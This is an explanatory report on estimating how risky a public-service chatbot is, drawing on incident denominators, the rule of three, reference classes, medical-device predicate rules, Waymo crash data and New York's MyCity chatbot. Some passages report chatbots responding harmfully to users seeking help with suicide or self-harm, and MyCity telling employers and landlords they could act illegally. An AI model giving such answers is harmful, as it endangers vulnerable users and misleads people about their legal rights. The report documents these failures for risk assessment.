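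The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold after 2006, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Reports of all kinds rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, either because the robots malfunctioned more often or because the manufacturer became more willing to report minor faults. Alemzadeh and colleagues assume that few injuries and deaths go unreported, because the FDA monitors whether manufacturers report them. If they are right, the rate of injuries and deaths is more reliable than the rate of all reports.

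The comparison of specialties is even more useful to a buyer, because the raw counts rank their risks in the wrong order. Gynaecology and urology together produced 4,759 reports, about ten times the 464 from heart, chest, head and neck surgery. But surgeons used the robots mostly for gynaecology and urology. Per 100,000 operations, the more complex heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 233 injuries, deaths and switches to non-robotic surgery, against 106 for gynaecology and urology. The exact ratio is uncertain, since nearly half of all the reports did not identify the specialty and the number of complex operations was itself an estimate.

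### Building a denominator for chatbots

No company publishes a chatbot equivalent of the number of operations, so Mengesha and colleagues tried to construct one. Their case study asks how many conversations a year involve a US user seeking support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot that encourages it or fails to discourage it. The question has to be fixed first because it defines both the exposure (all conversations in which US users seek such support) and the harm (those in which the chatbot answers badly).

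They then rank the evidence for each quantity in four tiers. The top tier is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash filings. The second is an estimate that combines partial sources, and the third is a range from experts. The last is abstention, used when the experts cannot agree or their plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. The conclusion gets the confidence level of its weakest input.

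They found no direct measurement for self-harm conversations, so they combined partial sources:

1. They took OpenAI's published numbers of weekly ChatGPT users and filled in the missing months by assuming steady growth.
2. They scaled these up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, then down to the 18% or so of its users who are in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
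3. OpenAI had said that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot gave the exposure.
4. OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations of this kind. From its charts, they put the share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

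| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated share with a harmful answer | 60% | 33% |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of three, so harm per conversation fell to about 55% of its earlier level. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer is right.) Each conversation became safer, but more people came to harm because many more were talking to chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating." A buyer who had only the AI Incident Database would have seen matching entries rise from two to 12 and concluded that the chatbots had become less safe.

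The result is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by OpenAI's own scores. Dividing harm by exposure largely cancels out the user numbers, which affect only how much each month counts towards the 2025 average. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore OpenAI's account of its own improvement, applied to every other company's chatbot. Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second largest chatbot, by May 2026, and ChatGPT's share of use was shrinking. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users, may have changed differently. OpenAI also measured the scores on deliberately difficult conversations, so the 2.4 million and 4 million may both be too high.

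Mengesha and colleagues disclose most of these assumptions and rate their confidence as medium. They allowed for the harm estimates being off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Their model then gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable", and 9.8% to "escalating", in which both exposure and harm per use rise. On these numbers, the harmful share also dropped from 60% to 8% within 2025, which yearly totals hide. For a city choosing a chatbot in 2026, the last three months matter more than the average.

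The case study also gives a rough idea of how small a reporting fraction can be. Six of the database's entries for 2025 concern individuals who harmed themselves or considered it. With an estimated 4 million harmful conversations, that is about one entry for every 670,000. Most of those conversations presumably did not lead to a reportable injury, so the two numbers are not fully comparable. But even if the ratio were off by a factor of a hundred, the fraction would be only about one in 6,700.

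Leaving a category unclassified is a legitimate result under this method. The researchers do so for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and nobody reports the failed attempts. A city could do the same. If it can't tell within a factor of 100 how often benefits chatbots cause serious errors, it can write "unknown" in the approval file, so that the next official doesn't read a blank as zero.

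### A denominator from two published numbers

Reports of problems with medical implants can lack a denominator too. MAGEC rods straighten the spines of young children with scoliosis. Filan, Bowey and Joyce (2024), in *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility*, found 1,016 usable reports of problems with these rods up to November 2023, but could not get the number of children with implants from the manufacturer. A London research centre had estimated 3,000 worldwide in May 2019, and Filan and colleagues assumed another 3,000 since then. On that estimate of 6,000 children, there was about one report for every six.

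They checked the assumption against the recall of 3,502 rods in February 2020. Most children have two rods, so 6,000 children would have about 12,000 rods, which seems plausible beside that number. This is only a rough check. If only 1,500 more children had received rods since 2019, the ratio would be about one in four or five, and if 6,000 had, one in nine.

The numerator is less reliable than the denominator. The manufacturer filed 99% of the reports, and the files rarely link two rods in the same child, so some children may appear twice. If every child did, the ratio would fall to one in 12. The count may also be too low. Doctors implanted the rods in many countries, but 87% of the reports came from the UK and the US, and failures elsewhere may not have reached an American database. Reports peaked at 319 in 2020, with 132 in April alone, just after two safety notices. Filan and colleagues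 say they cannot tell whether the notices, the pandemic or something else caused the peak. The one-in-six figure is good evidence that problems with these rods are common, but it is a poor basis for comparing them with a rival product whose ratio is, say, one in ten.

The study also makes it possible to estimate a reporting fraction, which is rarely possible. One version of the rod had an end cap that could come off. The FDA had received 12 reports of this before the February 2020 recall, equal to 0.34% of the 3,502 recalled rods. In its notice, the manufacturer put the true rate at 0.5%, or about 17 or 18 rods. On those figures, the public database held about two thirds of the cases the company knew about. The company has not published its method, and neither number includes caps that came loose without anyone noticing.

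Using the wrong denominator can be as misleading as having none. The manufacturer told doctors that a part called the drive pin broke in 5% of rods made before late March 2015. In Filan and colleagues' data, it had broken in 109 of 302 reported rods from that period (36%). (The published figure is 56.5%, because the study divided by the number of rods without a broken pin.) Two laboratories that examined rods removed from patients found broken pins in 52% and 59%. These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the laboratories and the FDA mostly see rods that have already failed, while a manufacturer can divide by every rod it has sold. A hospital that took 59% as the risk for its next patient would be far too pessimistic, but the 5% figure rests on a calculation nobody else can check.

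### Robotaxis: a field that counts its miles

Incident rates are easier to calculate when a company publishes how much its system has been used, as Waymo does for its driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer of these more serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

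The company made these comparisons itself and chose the benchmark. It raises the injury figure for human drivers by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and it weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but a buyer would want someone else to repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records for highly automated vehicles from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving or were not really crashes, and two that had no usable description, which left 736. They read each account and judged whether a reasonable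 person would have called the police, and only 22% met that test. Of the 89 crashes that met it and involved Waymo, 64 happened in driverless operation, and only those 64 could fairly be compared with human driving.

According to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers compared those 64 crashes in almost 50 million miles with 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.1 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. This is somewhat smaller than Waymo's 82% reduction for injury crashes, though the two figures cover different kinds of crash over different periods.

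Crash rates could not be calculated for the other companies, because US rules require these companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. A city that ranked the three companies by crash count would put Zoox first and Waymo last without knowing whether Zoox's ten crashes happened over one million miles or fifty million.

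Even a published denominator can be too small for a reliable comparison. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate over about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average around two crashes over that distance, so one fewer Waymo crash would have reversed the result. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles there and reported an injury crash rate 84% below the benchmark.

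### How much does a clean record prove?

Some products have no recorded incidents, and suppliers naturally like to mention it. How reassuring that is depends on the amount of use, and the calculation is short. Let p be the chance of a serious error in one conversation, and suppose that conversations are independent. The chance of getting through n conversations without any error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set that chance at 5%:

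(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If n conversations produce no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. A pilot of 1,000 conversations with no serious errors therefore leaves open a rate of up to 3,000 per million, which is 300 times the city's limit. To bring the upper bound down to 10 per million, the city needs 300,000 conversations without a serious error, which is as many as it expects in the whole first year. One serious error would raise the 3 to about 4.7, and the city would then need some 474,000 conversations.

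Waymo's figures for serious-injury crashes include three cities with none, and its results page reports a reduction of 100% for each.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles (3/n) | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers. Austin is borderline, because a stricter two-sided interval replaces the 3 with about 3.7 and puts the upper bound just above the benchmark. Atlanta's clean record is still compatible with a rate well above the human one.

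The rule also assumes that someone noticed and recorded every event. That may be true of the worst robotaxi crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their federal data and assumed that none had gone unreported, since a death would draw heavy media attention. It is a poor assumption when a chatbot causes a resident to miss a deadline and the resident never learns why. If only a fraction r of errors is recorded, the upper bound becomes 3/(n × r).

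Suppose a rival benefits chatbot has handled five million conversations with no recorded serious errors. If every serious error would have been discovered, its error rate is probably below 0.6 per million, well under the city's limit of 10 per million. If only one in a hundred would have been discovered, the upper bound rises to 60 per million, six times the limit. The city can rely on the clean record only if it believes that at least 6% of serious errors would have been discovered, and it has little basis for believing that.

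A supplier that says only "no known incidents" gives neither number, so the city has no denominator to put under the 3. The statement would also be true of a chatbot that had never answered a question.

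## When is another AI system similar enough to count?

A city that cannot learn a chatbot's own error rate has to estimate it from other systems, and the estimate depends on which systems it picks. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases used to estimate a probability for a new case, and a new case always belongs to many groups. The hypothetical city's chatbot is a government chatbot, a benefits chatbot, one of many products built on a particular language model, and one supplier's product. The figures below are invented and assume that every serious error became known.

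| Group | Conversations | Serious errors | Errors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government chatbots | 20,000,000 | 600 | 30 |
| Benefits chatbots | 4,000,000 | 60 | 15 |
| Chatbots on the same language model | 10,000,000 | 50 | 5 |
| The same product in other cities | 200,000 | 0 | 0 (upper bound 15) |

The city will accept up to 10 incidents per million. Government chatbots and benefits chatbots both exceed that rate, while chatbots that use the same model as the product are well below it. The product itself has no recorded incidents, but by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 15 per million.

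The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. This works when one group contains the other, as government chatbots include benefits chatbots. It doesn't help the city choose between benefits chatbots and chatbots on the same model, because neither group contains the other. The city could look only at benefits chatbots on the same model, but that group might have three members and no published counts.

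Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem remains even if probability is not defined as a frequency. Accounts that treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency have their own versions of it, unless they are so loose that they give no guidance. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The chance of a serious error given that the system is a benefits chatbot has a definite value, as does the chance given its language model, and the two don't conflict because there is no further unconditional chance. Hájek accepts that, in practice, someone must still decide which of these numbers to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise places the real difficulty in working out which objective considerations should constrain a belief about a single case.

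Unlike an insurer, which can check thousands of past predictions to see which grouping gave the most accurate forecasts, a city that buys one chatbot every few years gets only one result, after it has signed the contract.

### What device law counts as similar

US medical device regulators use a legal test for similarity. Under the 510(k) route, a new device must have the same intended use as an existing device, called the predicate, and raise no new safety questions. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for its reviewers and for industry, defines a difference in technology as a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features. A new group of patients does not automatically create a new intended use, but it does when the change could affect safety or effectiveness and a comparison with the predicate cannot show whether it does.

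By that standard, a chatbot keeps its intended use when it moves from one city's housing rules to another's. It probably doesn't when it moves from parking permits to housing support, because a wrong answer about rent can make someone lose their home, and the parking record contains no evidence about that kind of loss.

According to the guidance, the FDA gives the comparison weight partly because it has already found reasonable assurance that the predicate device is safe and effective. No agency has made such a finding about any city's chatbot. The system used for comparison may simply be one that nobody has switched off, in which case matching it proves little. Shapiro, a lawyer, defends the comparative approach in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. By his count, 98% of devices that need premarket review reach the market through such comparisons. The approach is easier to defend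 for devices with decades of use than for chatbots.

A city could also copy how the FDA rejects claims of equivalence. If no suitable predicate exists, or the new use or technology raises different questions, the device falls into the highest-risk class, and its maker normally has to demonstrate its safety without relying on a comparison. If the data are insufficient, the maker can submit more. An approval file could record these as separate findings, "no valid comparator" and "plausible comparator, evidence missing". Under the FDA's rule, a product with no comparator needs more testing, so a city would be reversing the rule if it approved a chatbot because it found no problems with any similar system.

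The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sets a stricter test for a manufacturer that wants to rely on another device's clinical data. Technically, the two devices must have similar designs, specifications and principles of operation, and be used under similar conditions. Biologically, the same materials must touch the same tissues for a similar length of time. Clinically, the devices must serve the same purpose at the same site in the body, in a similar population and with the same kind of user. Any remaining difference must be too small to have a clinically significant effect on safety or performance. For software, EU guidance from 2020 bases the comparison on how the algorithm works in principle, its purpose and its clinical performance, and does not require equivalent code.

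The EU also expects the manufacturer to have enough access to the other device's data to justify its claim. For implants and the highest-risk devices made by another company, the manufacturer needs a contract giving it full and continuing access to the technical file. Most claims that two chatbots are similar would fail this test, because a supplier rarely knows which model version its rival was running when something went wrong, and the city knows even less.

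### How similarity drifts

When a rule compares each device only with an earlier one, its predicate, small differences can add up until the newest device differs from the first in ways that matter. Critics call this predicate creep. Suppose each new device in a line fails 10% more often than its predicate, a gap too small for modest laboratory data to reveal. After ten clearances, the failure rate is 2.6 times the original.

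The standard example is the ASR XL, a hip replacement made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route without a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. These included older metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

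Surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse has a similar history. Heneghan and colleagues reported in *BMJ Open* in 2017 that 61 mesh products owed their clearance, directly or through a chain of other products, to two older ones, Mersilene mesh and the ProteGen sling. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen in 1999, but the recall did not affect the products further down the chain. Randomised trials appeared a median of five years after clearance. In 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina.

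Public buyers can build the same kind of chain. City B approves a chatbot because city A had no trouble with it, and city C approves it because B approved it. By the time the hypothetical city cites C, the supplier may have replaced the language model twice, and perhaps only A tested the chatbot. The city would do better to skip the intermediate approvals and look for the most recent system in the chain that someone tested.

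The FDA proposed a partial remedy for devices in its draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023). It asked manufacturers to prefer predicates that were tested with well-established methods, still perform as expected, have no unresolved safety problems and have not had a design-related recall. The agency had earlier considered publicising devices with predicates more than ten years old. After public comment it decided against judging by age alone, because an old implant may have valuable long-term data, whereas software, which includes chatbots, is more likely to have modern protections if it was cleared recently.

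The FDA's draft guidance gives incident histories a formal role in choosing a predicate, the earlier device that a new one is compared with. It advises manufacturers to search MAUDE and two other databases of reports. If a search on an infusion pump turns up frequent battery failures that caused serious injuries, the manufacturer should choose another predicate. If there is no other, it should explain how its own design deals with the problem. This advice is in tension with the FDA's warning that such reports cannot support comparisons between devices. But misleading reports do less harm to a manufacturer, which can usually pick another pump, than to a city, which may reject the best product on offer. Whether a predicate's recalls predict recalls of its successors is a separate, statistical question. The FDA still marked the guidance as a draft in March 2026, and its list of planned guidance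 describes it as "Under Construction".

### Matching by purpose

For AI systems, the closest equivalent to an "intended use" test is the method that Kornilova and colleagues described on the AI Incident Database's blog in August 2026. Searching by vendor or model name returns irrelevant incidents and misses relevant ones. For example, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a public inventory from New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation, names Microsoft as a vendor for a photo classifier in the 311 app, a translator for text messages, a writing tool in schools and a chatbot for businesses. A search for Microsoft to check one of these tools would also return incidents involving the others.

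Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer about refunds for bereavement travel, and a lawsuit followed. An airline is very different from a benefits office, but both use chatbots to tell the public about rules that cost people money if the answer is wrong. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that New York's commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, brought up the case at a panel about the city's own chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said, adding that the city could not risk losing that kind of trust even once. Kim had identified a good comparator by purpose, but the city's chatbot still gave wrong answers about rules.

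The method works in three steps:

1. A generative model reads an incident report and writes the statement of purpose that the organisation might plausibly have written before it deployed the system.
2. For a planned system, the model takes the organisation's own inventory entry and cuts it down to the purpose.
3. Software converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and ranks the incidents by their distance from the planned system.

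The rewriting matters because incident reports describe failures and usually omit what the system was for, while inventory entries state the system's purpose but surround it with administrative detail. An earlier approach had people work out each system's goals by hand, which Kornilova and colleagues call time-consuming and speculative.

The raw text of an incident report is a poor guide to similarity by itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 714* records the New York chatbot's illegal advice, and a copy of its page lists three similar incidents "by textual similarity", which involve a shift scheduler at Starbucks, TikTok's video recommendations and Zillow's house-price predictions. None of these systems is a chatbot that answers the public's questions. This one bad list doesn't prove that rewriting the reports would produce a good one.

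The closest measured evidence comes from a different task, linking news reports to the incidents they describe. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used embeddings for this task, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the same database. Embedding models consistently outperformed word matching, and adding the full description to the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 points. But two articles about one warehouse accident share a company, a place and a list of injuries, and an editor has already recorded which incident they belong to. No similar record exists of which incidents are relevant to a benefits chatbot.

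The method comes from Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the database. Kornilova is Trustible's director of machine learning, though the company did not pay for the post. She and her co-authors warn that the database has gaps in its coverage and that the generative model may misdescribe a system's purpose.

The second step is also limited because it discards data handling, controls and review status as noise. That makes sense for a search, but those details determine whether a wrong answer reaches a resident or a caseworker catches it first. A close match in purpose is therefore a reason to read about an incident, and the actual comparison of the systems starts after that.

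### What shared models have in common

Searching for incidents by component as well can help, because products built on the same base model (the general-purpose language model underneath) can fail in the same way, whatever their purpose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random guessing would give 33%. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

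Sharing a developer raised the agreement between two models' errors by 2 percentage points in the smaller dataset and 7 in the larger one. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could measure only in the larger dataset, added 8 points. The more accurate both models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. For a buyer, this weakens the component argument, because a record from the same company's model is only a little more relevant than one from a rival's. It also extends the argument to rivals' models, whose records are less independent than they look.

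Labels can also hide a connection. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer who asks a supplier only for its model's brand name could miss such a similarity.

Two other papers report the same tendency, with weaker evidence. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 picked the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The answer key may be wrong for some of them, which would produce this pattern.

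*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

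All of these studies test what models know without looking anything up. A benefits chatbot usually answers from documents that staff have loaded, so some of its errors come from an outdated page or a failed search. Another system built on the same model would not share those errors. The component search is most useful for faults that come from the model itself, such as inventing a rule when the documents don't contain one.

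### When engineers accept a service record

When safety engineers cannot fully inspect a component's design, they have rules for when its operating history can substitute for inspection. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a component can qualify as "proven in use" only if it has a restricted and specified function and a record of operation in one particular configuration. The conditions of that operation, including the connected systems and the people who operate the component, must be the same as in the new use or close enough. Operation counts only if every failure would have been detected and reported. Engineers must analyze the effect of any difference between the earlier conditions and the new ones.

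An annex to the standard specifies how much use is enough. At the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, software in continuous operation should have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours. The highest level requires 300 million hours. The figures for the lowest level match the hypothetical city's, with hours in place of conversations, because both come from the rule of three.

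The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2002 *Software Service History Handbook* covers similar questions for aviation, with worksheets on how problems were reported, what the software did, the environment it ran in and how much service time it accumulated.

Chatbots do badly against these criteria. A chatbot has no restricted function in the engineer's sense, because residents can ask anything in any words. Suppliers change versions often. The number of operating hours or conversations is seldom public. The requirement that all failures be reported rules out nearly every record of wrong answers.

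### Three comparators for the city's chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot is the obvious comparison for the hypothetical city. New York launched it in autumn 2023 to explain rules to business owners. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts how its reporters, working with the newsroom THE CITY, found that the chatbot wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and proposed cutting it to save money, and by 4 February the city had taken it down. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (July 2026) reports that the city kept most of its other AI tools.

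The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) documents this chatbot's record unusually well for a public chatbot, which makes it possible to apply the engineers' criteria one by one.

The MyCity chatbot kept its name while its underlying model changed. The city's technology chief told a council hearing in September 2024 that the chatbot had started on GPT-3.5 and had since moved to GPT-4, and citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024) dates that upgrade to the summer of 2024. By the 2025 inventory, it ran on GPT-4o. The illegal advice that made the chatbot famous came from the GPT-3.5 version.

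In March 2025 the city also added content from its 311 service, so the system began to answer questions about city services and benefits. The last eleven months of its history are therefore the most relevant to a benefits chatbot, but the press has covered them least.

Users asked MyCity just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. At that pace, it would have taken about 23 years to reach the 300,000 conversations that the hypothetical city expects in its first year.

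The Office of Technology and Innovation claimed the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, but the auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. By the auditors' method, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office's weekly reports for that month listed no inconsistent answers. But when the auditors asked the chatbot about business trash disposal, it said it had no information, and when they asked again it gave a detailed reply.

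Even the auditors' figures count inaccurate answers rather than serious errors, but they can be used to calculate how rare serious errors would have to be to meet the city's limit of 10 per million answers. With 7.3% of answers inaccurate, the chatbot would meet the limit only if no more than one inaccurate answer in 7,300 made somebody lose money or an entitlement. At 15.2%, the maximum would be one in 15,200. Such ratios are conceivable because many of the failures were refusals to answer, which probably do less harm than confident mistakes. Neither the audit nor the incident database's entry identifies a person who lost money by following MyCity's advice.

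The same public sources describe two other plausible comparators. One is the assistant that New York's Department of Youth and Community Development uses to answer the public's questions about after-school and family programmes. According to City & State (2026), it gives preset answers and handles 2,100 requests a day. The other is HELIX, a generative tool built on GPT-4o that lets health department staff ask general questions.

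Device law, the engineering criteria and the error studies suggest comparing systems by their use, users, base model and its version, safeguards, human review and setting. Suppose the proposed chatbot writes its own answers with a current model, works only from documents the city has approved, and passes difficult cases to a caseworker.

| | Proposed chatbot | MyCity | Youth department's assistant | HELIX |
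|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Benefits rules and deadlines | Business rules, later also city services and benefits | After-school, family and other programmes | General questions at work |
| Users | Residents | Business owners, residents, visitors | The public | Health department staff |
| Base model and version | Current model | GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, then GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure Language | GPT-4o |
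| Safeguards | Approved documents only | Disclaimers, topic limits, links to sources | Preset answers | Little public detail |
| Human review | Caseworker takes hard cases | None; the city classed it as "fully autonomous" | Answers fixed in advance | Staff see the answer first |
| Setting | One city's benefits office | New York City, public website | New York City, one department | New York City, internal |

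A mismatch matters when it opens or closes a way of harming someone, which is roughly what the FDA means by a different question of safety. The youth department's assistant shows how much one mismatch can matter. It handles 2,100 requests a day, or about 770,000 a year. If it had gone a year without a serious error, and someone would have noticed every one, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be about 4 per million, well below the city's limit. It is also a fairly good match on use and users. But the assistant gives preset answers, so it cannot invent a deadline as the proposed chatbot could. Its clean year would therefore be no evidence about how often the chatbot would invent one, which is the failure the city fears most. The assistant's record could still show which questions residents ask and how often preset answers go out of date.

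HELIX has the opposite profile. It is a generative system, so it can make things up, but its users are employees who can check an answer before acting on it. An invented rule that might only be a nuisance to them could lead a resident using the proposed chatbot to lose a benefit, so few reported incidents among staff would be weak evidence about the risk to residents. HELIX also runs on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, while a product bought at the end of 2026 will probably run on a model several generations newer.

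MyCity matches best on use and users, but not on version, safeguards or human review. Despite those mismatches, a bad record can still be useful, more so than a good one. If MyCity had been flawless, the city could not have assumed the same of a chatbot with a different model and different documents. How far any such record should change a numerical estimate depends on how the city weights the comparators. The auditors found that MyCity gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail once they had tidied the word order. Typing "nyc" for "NYC" also changed its answers. The auditors worried about users with learning disabilities or with English as a second language, who are also likely to be among the people asking about housing support. The city can test every bidder's chatbot with both kinds of question in an afternoon, whichever model it runs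 on.

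## Do problems with a similar product predict problems with a new one?

Comparing the proposed chatbot with MyCity improves the city's estimate only if a product is more likely to have problems when a similar one has had them. Researchers can test that assumption on medical devices, because a 510(k) submission names the older devices that the new one resembles, called predicates, and the FDA publishes recalls. They can then check whether devices are recalled more often when their predicates were recalled. *JAMA* published two such studies on 10 January 2023.

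### Serious recalls in a device's ancestry

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 156 medical devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They identified the predicates (the earlier devices cited as similar to get authorization) for 127 of them. Of those 127, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. US law allows recalled devices to be used as predicates.

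The 44.1% is the share of failed devices that had recalled predicates. A buyer can't use it as a forecast, which would require knowing how often devices fail when their predicates did. If 44% of trouble-free devices also had recalled predicates, a predicate's recall would not help predict whether a device will fail.

Kadakia and colleagues therefore also studied later devices. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later ones, which the researchers call descendants. Compared with a matched group, descendants of recalled predicates had 6.40 times the risk of a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). The interval is wide because Class I recalls are rare, but even its lower end is far above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

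Matching here means pairing each recalled predicate with a similar one that had no such recall, then comparing the descendants of both. If researchers match an infusion pump with another infusion pump, the higher risk of pumps in general can't explain a difference between their descendants. But matching controls only for the characteristics they match on, and some important ones, such as how hard a company looks for faults, are difficult to find in public data.

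The timing of the recalls is a bigger problem for a buyer. According to Medical Xpress' *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices, study finds* (2023), only about one in four of the recalled predicates was recalled before the FDA cleared the newer device. A buyer checking at clearance could not have known about the other recalls. If the same proportion applies to the 56 devices, about 14 of the 127 had a predicate that had already been recalled. A buyer who refused all 14 would have avoided 11% of the devices that went on to a serious recall. This estimate is rough because one device can have several predicates.

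The sixfold ratio may have a similar weakness, because it could include devices cleared before their predicates were recalled. One recall can also cover two generations of a product line, so a single fault would count against both. The ratio is good evidence that related devices tend to fail together, but weaker evidence that an existing record predicts a new product's failure.

A Class I recall is unlikely even at six times the usual risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) puts the chance of one within nine years at 0.9% for 510(k) devices. Multiplying by 6.40 for devices with a recalled predicate gives 5.8%, or between 3.2% and 10.3% across the confidence interval. The matched devices may have had a higher risk than the average 510(k) device, in which case 5.8% is too low.

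The FDA also stressed that such recalls are rare, citing fewer than 150 in five years against more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway (Herper 2023, *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). This comparison makes the risk look smaller than it is. At the current pace of a little over 3,000 clearances a year, 120,000 devices would take about four decades to clear, and many of them must have left the market long before the five years began. A low overall recall rate also doesn't change the relative risk. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research and a critic of the pathway, called the predictive relationship "pretty impressive."

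A device's own past may be more informative than its predicate's. Of the 156 devices, 44 (28.2%) had an earlier Class I recall. If 0.9% is a fair guide to how common such recalls are, they were about 30 times as common among these devices as among 510(k) devices generally. Some of that difference must come from the type of device, since a faulty ventilator is more dangerous than a faulty scalpel. But the difference still gives the hypothetical city a reason to check the same chatbot's record elsewhere before a rival's, provided the supplier hasn't rebuilt the product since.

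### A larger sample and a smaller effect

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had had a Class I or Class II recall. The researchers used an algorithm to extract from public documents each device's predicates, the earlier devices it was cleared as equivalent to, and counted the ongoing recalls among them. That count is closer to a buyer's position, because a buyer can look up a recall that is already under way.

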